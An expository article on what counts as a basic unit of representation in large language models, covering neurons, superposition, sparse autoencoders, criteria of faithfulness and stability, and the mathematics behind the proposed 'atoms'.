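# What counts as a basic unit of representation in a large language model

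## Neurons, learned features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list step by step to produce a prediction. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but a list of two thousand numbers does not by itself explain the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain this behaviour from the network's internal workings, therefore starts by dividing the lists into basic units of representation, which are parts that a person can describe one at a time.

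The oldest candidate for a basic unit is the single neuron. Since 2023, much of the field has instead worked with learned features, patterns across many neurons that a second, smaller network extracts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that neither neurons nor learned features are both stable and faithful to the model's internal values, and proposed units they call atoms.

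### From token to activation

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that turns up in many experiments on this question, the vector has 2,304 numbers. It then passes through 26 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the running total, so that

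$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + v^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of attention and $v^{l}$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and it may come from the residual stream, from a block's output or from inside an MLP.

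Neurons sit inside the MLP. The block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function along the way, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer list. The final matrix has one column for each neuron, which means that (leaving aside any constant term) the MLP's output is a sum:

$$v = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_m w_m$$

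Here $n_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ on this token, and $w_j$ is its column, a direction that stays the same for every text. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this sum when they assess neurons as candidate units. Each active neuron adds a multiple of its direction to the output, and a neuron with zero activity adds nothing. Because the block computes its output with this sum, a description in terms of neurons leaves nothing out.

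One reason to prefer a neuron to an arbitrary mixture of neurons is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The coordinates of a word's starting vector are not special in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble them, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and have a model that behaves identically. The nonlinear function may encourage meanings to line up with neurons, but it does not force them to.

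### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Individual neurons often do not correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron would respond to one coherent kind of input. An observer who knows that this polysemantic neuron is active learns little about the text, and switching it off may disturb the model's handling of all four kinds of text.

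The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") as directions in activation space, and that it represents more features than the space has dimensions.

Three arrows of length 1, drawn from a dot on a sheet of paper and spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent Korean text, dialogue and citations. At most two arrows can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so these three overlap, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If the text is Korean and has neither of the other features, the activation is the Korean arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes these to 1, 0 and 0. If Korean and dialogue are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half strength.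 If all three are equally present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so the information about which features are present is lost.

This kind of storage works as long as few features are active at once. The sheet also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. If its horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, the vertical neuron's activation rises for dialogue and falls for citations, while the horizontal neuron responds to all three features. Neither neuron represents only one feature.

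A real activation space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a sheet of paper, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that arrange their features along such directions once the features are sparse enough. From the one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues later extracted a direction for Arabic script that no one would have found by examining the neurons one at a time. It has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three weights with the greatest magnitude are negative.

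Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. The same researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. This result persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build models without polysemantic neurons and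 to look for better units in existing models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, the task is to recover the dictionary, and the entries used for each token, from the activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this task as sparse dictionary learning, a problem studied since the 1990s. Requiring most of the coefficients in each sum to be zero makes the task tractable. Without that requirement, three directions in a plane would leave three unknown coefficients and only two coordinates to find them from.

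A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network with one hidden layer that solves the problem approximately. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

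$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

The encoder's matrix gives every dictionary entry a score, and the activation rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The nonzero numbers left in $f$ are the strengths of the active entries. The decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. A learned feature therefore consists of a test in the encoder for when it is active and a direction in the decoder. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, call these the encoder view and the decoder view. A researcher can study which texts activate the feature, or how its direction relates to those of other features.

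Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises activity. Bricken and colleagues penalise the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), and Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active entries (L0). The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the first term. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high value switches off more entries and loses information, while a low value gives a better reconstruction but uses more entries, which are then harder to interpret.

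SAEs differ mostly in the activation rule. The 2023 versions used a ReLU, which keeps every positive score. A TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest scores for each token and discards the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets the others to zero, so some tokens can use more entries than others. He and colleagues combine the two designs by training with TopK and then switching to a threshold that lets through $K$ entries on average. Hu and colleagues (2026) add a BiJumpReLU, which has one threshold for positive scores and another for negative ones, so an entry can also be active when its score is negative.

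A small example shows why the rule matters. A plane has three dictionary directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the activation is (3, 4). The activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third alone. If the axes are neurons, the first description is the one in terms of neurons. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but both penalties are lower for the third direction alone, with an L0 of 1 instead of 2 and an L1 of 5 instead of 7. An encoder that measures the activation along each direction gives scores of 3, 4 and 5.

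| Activation rule | Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, bias of −4 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

With a plain ReLU, the two unwanted entries stay active and the reconstruction is twice too long. A negative bias removes them but also subtracts 4 from the wanted entry. Larger encoder weights could restore the 5, but only for activations of this size. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem because they choose which entries to keep separately from measuring their strengths. A threshold of 4.5 can still fail, however, because the activation (6, 8) gives scores of 6, 8 and 10, which all exceed it. The cause is the dictionary, whose directions overlap by as much as 0.8. Smaller overlaps would lower the unwanted scores, so a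 threshold would work for a wider range of activation sizes.

An SAE is trained only on activations, and its loss does not include the model's next-token predictions, so a low loss cannot show that the model uses the directions in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method because stronger dictionary learning algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE has much the same form as an MLP and should have similar capabilities. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

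### From single neurons to public dictionaries

Researchers started with neurons because early networks were small enough to inspect in full. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the practice to 1986, when the paper that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way of training neural networks, inspected every activation and weight of its example network. By the late 2010s researchers were forcing neurons on and off to see what changed, and in 2020 a method for scoring the causal importance of single neurons and attention heads made this approach popular for language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for units other than neurons in 2022, and the two SAE papers of 2023 provided a way to find them. Dictionaries then grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues had gone up to 131,072 learned features for their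 512 neurons; by mid-2024 dictionaries had reached 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, both closed models. Researchers outside those companies got comparable material in August 2024 with Gemma Scope, a public release of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million learned features. Producing it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope followed in October with 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, covering four sites in each of 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) extends the series to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

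Researchers choose units carefully because later work depends on them. A circuit explains a behaviour as a chain of units, each affecting the next. An edit changes the behaviour by changing some units and leaving others alone. An auditor looks for concerning units, such as one that is active when the model deceives a user. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a request. It may have refused because it represented the request as toxic, or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group, and only the first reason is likely to carry over safely to new requests. An auditor whose units mix toxicity with mentions of the group cannot tell which reason led to the refusal.

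Neurons still have one advantage, which is that they are part of the model, so a researcher can examine all of them without training anything. Studying directions that do not line up with neurons requires an extra module such as an SAE, and that module's errors carry over into every circuit, edit and audit that relies on it.

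## What a good unit has to do

A dictionary that adds errors of its own is worth using only if its units are better than the neurons it replaces, so researchers need a standard for comparing them. Hu and colleagues propose that units should be faithful, meaning that they account for the model's activations, and stable, meaning that each one keeps its identity. Each criterion includes several requirements, and a unit can meet one while failing another.

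### Faithful to what

The easiest demand to measure is that the units rebuild the activation. The usual score, R², compares the total reconstruction error with the total spread of the activations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|x_1-\hat{x}_1\|^2 + \dots + \|x_N-\hat{x}_N\|^2}{\|x_1-\bar{x}\|^2 + \dots + \|x_N-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the activations, $\hat{x}_1$ to $\hat{x}_N$ are their reconstructions and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that is only as good as the average, and negative for a worse one.

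The units should also preserve the model's output. Researchers check this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and measuring how much the next-token predictions change. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and takes the values (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) equally often, and the later layers use only the second number. A unit that captures only the first number has an R² of 0.99 but loses the only number the later layers use, while a unit that captures only the second has an R² of 0.01 and leaves the output unchanged. This happens because R² weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the model may depend heavily on a direction along which they vary little.

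The strictest demand is that the units match the steps the model computes. Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) describes a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. The model uses six directions. A dictionary could have one entry for each direction, or nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and every activation is the sum of one colour and one shape. Both dictionaries then rebuild every activation exactly, so both preserve the output. But if a later layer reads only the colour, only the six-entry dictionary has a unit for what that layer reads, because the nine-entry dictionary spreads each colour over three units. An SAE's loss would still favour the nine entries, because each activation needs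 one active entry instead of two, and the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to about 1.41.

### Stable in what respect

Stability has at least four senses, each with its own test.

| What stays the same | How to check |
|---|---|
| A unit's meaning across inputs | Read a wide range of texts that activate the unit |
| The description of an activation | Look for another, equally short combination of entries that gives the same activation |
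| The units across training runs | Train the dictionary again from a new random start and match the entries |
| The units across dictionary sizes | Train a smaller or larger dictionary and match the entries |

Neurons can describe an activation uniquely without each having a single meaning. Inside the MLP, the neurons are the activation's coordinates, so only one list of neuron values gives each activation. Hu and colleagues grant that coordinate axes have this property because they are at right angles. But a neuron can be polysemantic, like the one Bricken and colleagues found. At the MLP's output, the description is no longer unique either. The output is a sum of more neuron directions than it has dimensions, so different patterns of neuron activity can add up to the same vector.

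Two dictionaries can also have different units even if each gives unique descriptions. The six-entry dictionary for coloured shapes allows only one description of a red circle, and so does the nine-entry dictionary if only one entry may be active at a time. If one training run found the six entries and the next found the nine, both dictionaries would pass a test of unique description but share no units. Units may also stay the same across training runs but change with the size of the dictionary. For example, every run with room for six entries might find the colours and shapes, while every run with room for nine finds the combinations. Researchers look for such changes by matching entries between dictionaries, or by stitching entries from a large dictionary into a small one.

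A dictionary with all fifteen entries would not give unique descriptions, since a red circle could be described by one combined entry or by a colour entry plus a shape entry. Hu and colleagues argue that entries can have single meanings only if descriptions are unique, and this dictionary shows why they might think so. If the encoder uses a combined entry only for red circles, the entry for red is active for red squares and red triangles but not for red circles. However, an encoder is a fixed rule that always gives the same activation the same description, so the entry for red would still have a consistent meaning, although an odd one that a researcher could easily miss.

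In the lay summary of *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu and colleagues write that a good atom "should stay clear when the model sees different text", which is a claim about meaning across inputs. The paper measures a different kind of stability. Its score, q*, depends on how many entries are active at once and how much the entries' directions overlap. A high score is evidence that activations have only one sparse description, but computing it doesn't require comparing the texts that activate a unit.

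The paper distinguishes unique description from single meaning. It calls unique description "monorepresentationality", which one can prove, and leaves single meaning to separate experiments. In their later paper, Hu and colleagues add that unique description is not sufficient for single meaning, because a well-defined unit may encode distinctions that match no human category. Someone who read only the lay summary could easily mistake a high q* for proof that atoms keep their meanings from text to text.

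### Perfect scores that explain nothing

Perfect reconstruction is easy to achieve. An activation with 2,304 numbers is a sum of 2,304 coordinate directions, each multiplied by one of the numbers, so the coordinates reconstruct it with an R² of 1. Rotating the coordinate axes also gives an R² of 1, and there are infinitely many rotations. Researchers therefore can't use a perfect R² to choose which directions to study. Each of these descriptions also needs 2,304 numbers, so it is no shorter than the activation.

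Requiring sparsity rules out the coordinates but allows another trivial solution. A researcher could store a million activations and give each its own dictionary entry, pointing in the same direction. Each stored activation would then need only one active entry, and R² would be 1. Each entry can respond to a single example, so it has no unrelated meanings. The dictionary would even pass Hu and colleagues' test of unique description, because their condition allows more overlap between entries when fewer are active. With one active entry, it allows any overlap unless two entries lie on the same line. Smith credits Leo Gao, lead author on an OpenAI paper about SAEs, with pointing out that unlimited dictionary size is uninteresting for this reason.

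Testing a dictionary on new inputs shows whether its entries are reusable units or stored examples. Suppose that the training data for the coloured shapes include every combination except red triangles. A dictionary of colours and shapes can still reconstruct a red triangle exactly, because red and triangle both occur in other combinations. A dictionary of combinations has only eight entries, and the closest ones match the red triangle in colour or shape, but not both. Using one of these leaves a squared error of 1.5 on an activation whose squared length is 2.

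Scores should therefore come from activations outside the training set. In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from about 20,000 names in the CounterFact dataset and scored the resulting atoms on the same names. They describe no separate test set. Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has more than 36,000 entries, enough to give each name its own. Many atoms respond to several names (one responds to both Shanghai and Beijing), so the atoms are not simply stored names. But the scores don't measure how well the atoms would describe other text.

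### The case for fundamental units

Hu and colleagues think that fundamental units exist and that researchers can define them before deciding what they mean. Infinitely many sets of directions can add up to the same activations. To choose among these sets, they require that each unit can be detected and manipulated without interference from the others. Directions at right angles meet this requirement, but a space has only as many of these as it has dimensions. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, offers a way past this limit. If only a few units are active at once, the many nearly perpendicular directions that superposition relies on can remain distinguishable.

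The ordinary dot product doesn't reliably show which directions are at right angles, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first changes them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. If the next set of weights adds the second coordinate back to the first, the model's outputs stay the same. Hu and colleagues therefore measure angles with an "atomic inner product", which they derive from the dictionary and estimate from the model's activations. They define atoms as directions that are nearly at right angles under this product and that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the activations.

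This definition has the advantage of not depending on human concepts or on a particular type of network. It allows neurons and learned features to be compared on the same scale, and it can fail, because a model whose activations have no sparse description would score badly. These properties make it more useful than judging whether a unit is fundamental by how sensible its top examples look.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an independent reason to expect one natural set of units. In its example, someone sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better once scenes vary.

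Likewise, the nine-entry dictionary for the coloured shapes works only because colour and shape always have equal strength. If an activation contains 0.3 of red and 0.9 of circle, no multiple of the "red circle" entry equals it, but the six-entry dictionary can still rebuild it. Peng and colleagues prove that if an exact sparse dictionary exists and the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary is as efficient. They acknowledge that a sceptic could treat so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise. Whether real activations have an exact sparse dictionary has to be tested by experiment.

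### The case against a complete set

Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers it well supported that models represent some or many features as directions, but speculative that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the stronger claim and this assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model, and one could check the model's safety by going through the catalogue.

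No one has a good account of what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and it is unclear whether a model should have one unit for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. A larger catalogue does not settle this, because it may just list more combinations, as the nine-entry dictionary does. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name and cannot see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

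A unit may also have a role without having a meaning that shows in the text. If a model kept count of how many times it had repeated a step, as computer programs often do, the counter could be essential to the computation but correspond to nothing in the input or output. A unit's role may also vary with the task. When Smith studied how small models called Pythia handle relative clauses, some learned features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated those features suggested something more specific. Smith concludes that a unit's meaning comes from its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

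Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player with an internal picture of the board still has to work out a legal move from it, and adding another picture inside the first would only postpone the problem. At some point the player must follow the rules without consulting a representation of them. A network could likewise move knights correctly using a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no unit that represents how knights move. Smith also considers AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for that choice may not be represented anywhere in the system.

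A perfect R² would not refute Smith's argument, because it would show only that a dictionary captures the activations at one layer, whereas the knowledge Dennett has in mind lies in how the network turns one set of activations into the next. But the argument shows only that a complete set of units need not exist, and a particular model may still have one. It also does little to undermine Hu and colleagues' definition, which does not require atoms to have simple meanings. The argument matters most for safety checks that depend on finding every unit. A researcher looking for an example of a worrying representation can still use an incomplete dictionary.

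### Choosing a unit for a causal question

Mueller and colleagues approach the problem by asking what a researcher wants to explain. They treat units as mediators, which are the intermediate causes between a model's input and its output. To measure the importance of a mediator $z$, a researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with $z$ set to another value, and compares some measure $m$ of the output:

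$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z=z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z=z_2))$$

IE stands for indirect effect, $z_1$ is the mediator's normal value, and "do" means the researcher sets the value by force. In the earlier example of the refused request, suppose the probability of refusal is 0.9. If it falls to 0.2 when a researcher gives the toxicity unit its value from a harmless request, that unit's indirect effect is 0.7. If doing the same to the demographic-group unit lowers the probability only to 0.85, that unit's indirect effect is 0.05. For this request, the evidence would favour toxicity as the reason for refusing.

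Different units suit different goals. The full output of a layer can show where in the model a behaviour arises, but it combines everything the layer represents. Single neurons are more specific and easy to test individually, but testing groups is harder because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups. Directions that do not line up with neurons are often easier to interpret. SAEs are one tool for finding such directions. Mueller and colleagues describe them as correlational, so a researcher still has to show by intervention that the learned features affect the behaviour.

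This view still allows researchers to reject units. Once they have chosen a behaviour and a measure, an intervention can show that a unit has no effect or that a different kind of unit explains more. Mueller and colleagues ask for standard evaluations that would make such comparisons possible, and for new kinds of mediator beyond the mostly linear ones now used. Researchers could compare atoms with other units in this way even if atoms are not fundamental.

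The approach is less helpful to an auditor who does not yet know which behaviour to worry about. That auditor needs units that are useful for many questions, including unforeseen ones, and this is the best practical reason to keep looking for a general set of units.

### Units, concepts and propositions

A unit that researchers understand well may not represent a concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes interpretability research that explains a system's algorithms from research that explains its representations. For Chalmers, a pattern of activity is a representation only if it stands for something, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. A researcher might therefore understand what a component does in an algorithm without finding anything in the world that it represents. Smith's loop counter could be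 such a unit.

A concept does not need its own unit. Hu and colleagues compared atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts into small elements of meaning. A single atom matched an element almost completely in only about 1% of cases, and most elements required more than six atoms from different layers. They conclude that atoms are usually finer than human concepts. If so, editing one atom may change only part of a concept.

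Concepts also don't specify propositions, which are complete claims that can be true or false. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition leaves out the system's attitude towards it. A system might believe that lenders often deny loans to members of a certain group, or it might have this as a goal, and the same concepts could be active in both cases.

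## Mathematical results on unique sparse descriptions

Hu and colleagues base their theory of atoms on a classical mathematical result about when a dictionary gives unique descriptions.

### Three arrows and two descriptions

The three arrows for Korean text, dialogue and citations, spaced 120 degrees apart on a sheet of paper, add up to zero. It follows that

$$d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$$

The point $-d_3$ can therefore be described either as Korean plus dialogue, each with strength 1, or as citations with strength −1. The point alone is not enough to tell which description is correct.

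The second description is possible only if strengths can be negative. Each point on the sheet lies on an arrow or between two neighbouring arrows, so without negative strengths, only one combination of at most two arrows reaches it. If all three arrows can be active, the ambiguity returns, because raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't move the point. This matters for SAEs because ReLU and JumpReLU never produce negative strengths, while BiJumpReLU can produce both signs.

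### The coherence condition

The coherence of a dictionary, written $\mu$, is the largest overlap between any two of its directions. If every direction has length 1, the overlap of two directions is their dot product without its sign. The three arrows have a coherence of 0.5. Compressed sensing provides a simple test, which Hu and colleagues take from work by Donoho and Elad (2003) and Tropp (2004). Descriptions with at most $K$ active entries are unique if

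$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two different descriptions, each with at most $K$ active entries, give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a list of strengths $h$, at most $2K$ of them nonzero, whose directions cancel out:

$$h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots = 0$$

Let $h_j$ be the strength with the largest magnitude, and take the dot product of the whole sum with $d_j$. Entry $j$ contributes $h_j$ because its direction has length 1. At most $2K-1$ other entries have nonzero strengths, and each contributes at most $\mu|h_j|$ in magnitude. These contributions must cancel $h_j$ for the total to be zero, which requires $(2K-1)\mu$ to be at least 1. If $\mu$ is below $1/(2K-1)$, they cannot cancel it, so the two descriptions must be the same.

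The bound tightens quickly as more entries become active.

| Active entries, $K$ | Coherence must be below | Smallest angle between two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | anything above 0° |
| 2 | 0.333 | 70.5° |
| 9 | 0.059 | 86.6° |
| 50 | 0.010 | 89.4° |

The three arrows satisfy the condition for one active entry but not for two. Nine active entries is a realistic number for atoms, since the SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and names had between 8 and 10 on average. TopK SAEs are commonly set to use 50.

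Under the same condition, the sparse description also has the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all exact descriptions, including those with many active entries. Hu and colleagues use this result to justify the L1 penalty in their training loss.

The coherence condition is sufficient for unique descriptions but not necessary. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, above the limit of 0.333 for two active entries, yet every point in the plane is a combination of them in exactly one way. Combinations are also unique for any linearly independent set, meaning a set in which no direction is a combination of the others. For a larger dictionary, descriptions with up to $K$ active entries are unique exactly when every set of $2K$ directions is linearly independent. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, almost certainly meet this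 requirement for $K$ up to 1,152.

Researchers use coherence anyway because they can compute it, whereas checking every set of $2K$ directions would take far too long. Low coherence also protects against small errors. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on squared lengths which implies that, if two descriptions differ by $h$, their activations are at least

$$\sqrt{1-(2K-1)\mu}\;\|h\|$$

apart. With nine active entries and a coherence of 0.03, the factor is 0.7, so clearly different descriptions give clearly different activations. A linearly independent set with large overlaps offers less protection, because two very different descriptions may give almost the same activation.

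This protection matters because the uniqueness theorem assumes exact reconstruction of activations, which SAEs rarely achieve. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on the condition is only an upper bound for published SAEs with poor reconstructions.

A separate calculation, which is not part of atom theory, shows how demanding the condition is. The Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, states that $N$ directions in $H$ dimensions must have a coherence of at least

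$$\sqrt{\frac{N-H}{H(N-1)}}$$

Hu and colleagues' first dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 36,864 entries in 2,304 dimensions, so its coherence is at least 0.020. The condition can therefore hold for at most 25 active entries. No dictionary of this size could meet it with 50 active entries.

### Angles that do not depend on coordinates

Coherence depends on angles, which change with the choice of coordinates. Hu and colleagues first made this argument about a model's last layer, and in their later paper Hu and colleagues extend it to any layer. Let $h$ be the activation, $A$ any invertible matrix and $f$ everything the network does after that layer. They define a new activation and a new function:

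$$h' = Ah, \qquad f'(z) = f(A^{-1}z)$$

Then $f'(h') = f(h)$, so no test of the model's outputs can distinguish the two versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary angles are not canonical, meaning the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer them to the angles in another version.

They look instead for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes all the atoms perpendicular. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the atoms. Since nothing marks out one atom in advance, they also require every atom to have the same length. If there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions, these two requirements lead to the atomic inner product:

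$$\langle d_i, d_j\rangle_{\tilde S} = d_i^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_j$$

This formula solves the problem of coordinates. Replacing $D$ with $AD$ gives

$$(AD)^{\top}(ADD^{\top}A^{\top})^{-1}(AD) = D^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}D$$

so every overlap stays the same.

However, a model's computation may give a reason to prefer certain coordinates even if its outputs do not. This objection is independent of Hu and colleagues' papers. Gemma 2 models repeatedly divide an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its ordinary length. After a general change of coordinates, the rewritten network would have to undo the change before each of these steps, so it would no longer have the Gemma 2 architecture. The MLP's nonlinear function likewise acts on each neuron separately.

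Hu and colleagues also tested the atomic inner product on 14 models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded activations for 128 names and measured the angle between every pair. With ordinary angles, the centre of the distribution was well away from 90 degrees, even though most of the names were unrelated. When they measured the angles with the atomic inner product, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia activations per layer, the centre moved to about 90 degrees. They concluded that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry of the activations.

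An independent check suggests that this result comes from the correction itself. In the test, Hu and colleagues replaced $(DD^{\top})^{-1}$ with $(\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}])^{-1}$, where $k$ is an activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the sample. This matrix rescales the activations so that their average squared length is $H$, the number of dimensions. The squared length of the average activation, which is also the average dot product of two independently drawn activations, is then at most 1, so the typical angle must be close to 90 degrees when $H$ is in the thousands. The correction would produce such angles in almost any data, with or without atoms. The estimate also matches the formula with $D$, up to scale, only if the atoms' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal average squares.

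Another line of research leads to a similar ambiguity about coordinates. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) starts from the evidence for superposition, uses sparse coding to separate the features, and then uses behavioural tasks to assess whether the features match human concepts.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a preprint, explains the first step of this programme using a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) about a broad class of networks trained to recognise objects. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, these networks recover the variables behind the data, but only up to a linear transformation. The activations therefore contain the right variables mixed together by an unknown matrix, and sparsity offers a way to unmix them.

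This is a stronger kind of claim than Hu and colleagues' argument about coordinates because it connects activations to variables in the world. But the theorem covers object recognition, and it may or may not extend to models that predict text.

### What counts as an atom

Hu and colleagues call a dictionary $D$ an atom set if it meets two conditions. Every activation $m$ must equal $D\delta$, where $\delta$ is a list of strengths with at most $K$ nonzero entries, and no two atoms may overlap by more than a small number $\varepsilon$ under the atomic inner product.

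The definition does not fix $K$, and Hu and colleagues note that it does not require a particular degree of sparsity. An independent check shows that the atomic inner product makes any $H$ linearly independent directions perpendicular if they form the whole dictionary. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become perpendicular in a dictionary that contains only those two. The 2,304 coordinates of an activation in Gemma 2 2B are therefore an atom set with $K = 2{,}304$, and so is any rotated or skewed version of them. The definition identifies interesting units only when $K$ is small.

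### How q* turns the condition into a score

In practice, a large dictionary will contain some pairs of directions with large overlaps, and some activations will use many entries. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the strict condition with a score based on quantiles. For a fraction $q$, let $K_q$ be the smallest number such that at least a fraction $q$ of activations have $K_q$ or fewer active entries. Let $\mu_q$ be the smallest overlap such that at least a fraction $q$ of pairs of directions overlap by no more than that. The distinguishability score is the largest fraction at which the two numbers still meet the condition:

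$$q^* = \sup\left\{q : \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q-1}\right\}$$

For example, suppose 90% of activations use at most 8 entries and 90% of pairs overlap by at most 0.035. The limit for 8 entries is 0.067, so the condition holds at 0.90. Suppose also that 99% of activations use at most 12 entries and 99% of pairs overlap by at most 0.055. The limit for 12 entries is 0.043, so the condition fails at 0.99. The score is then between 0.90 and 0.99.

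Hu and colleagues conclude that, if the condition holds at $q$, at least a fraction $q$ of activations meet the requirements for a unique description. This does not follow, because the uniqueness theorem applies only when every pair of directions is below the limit.

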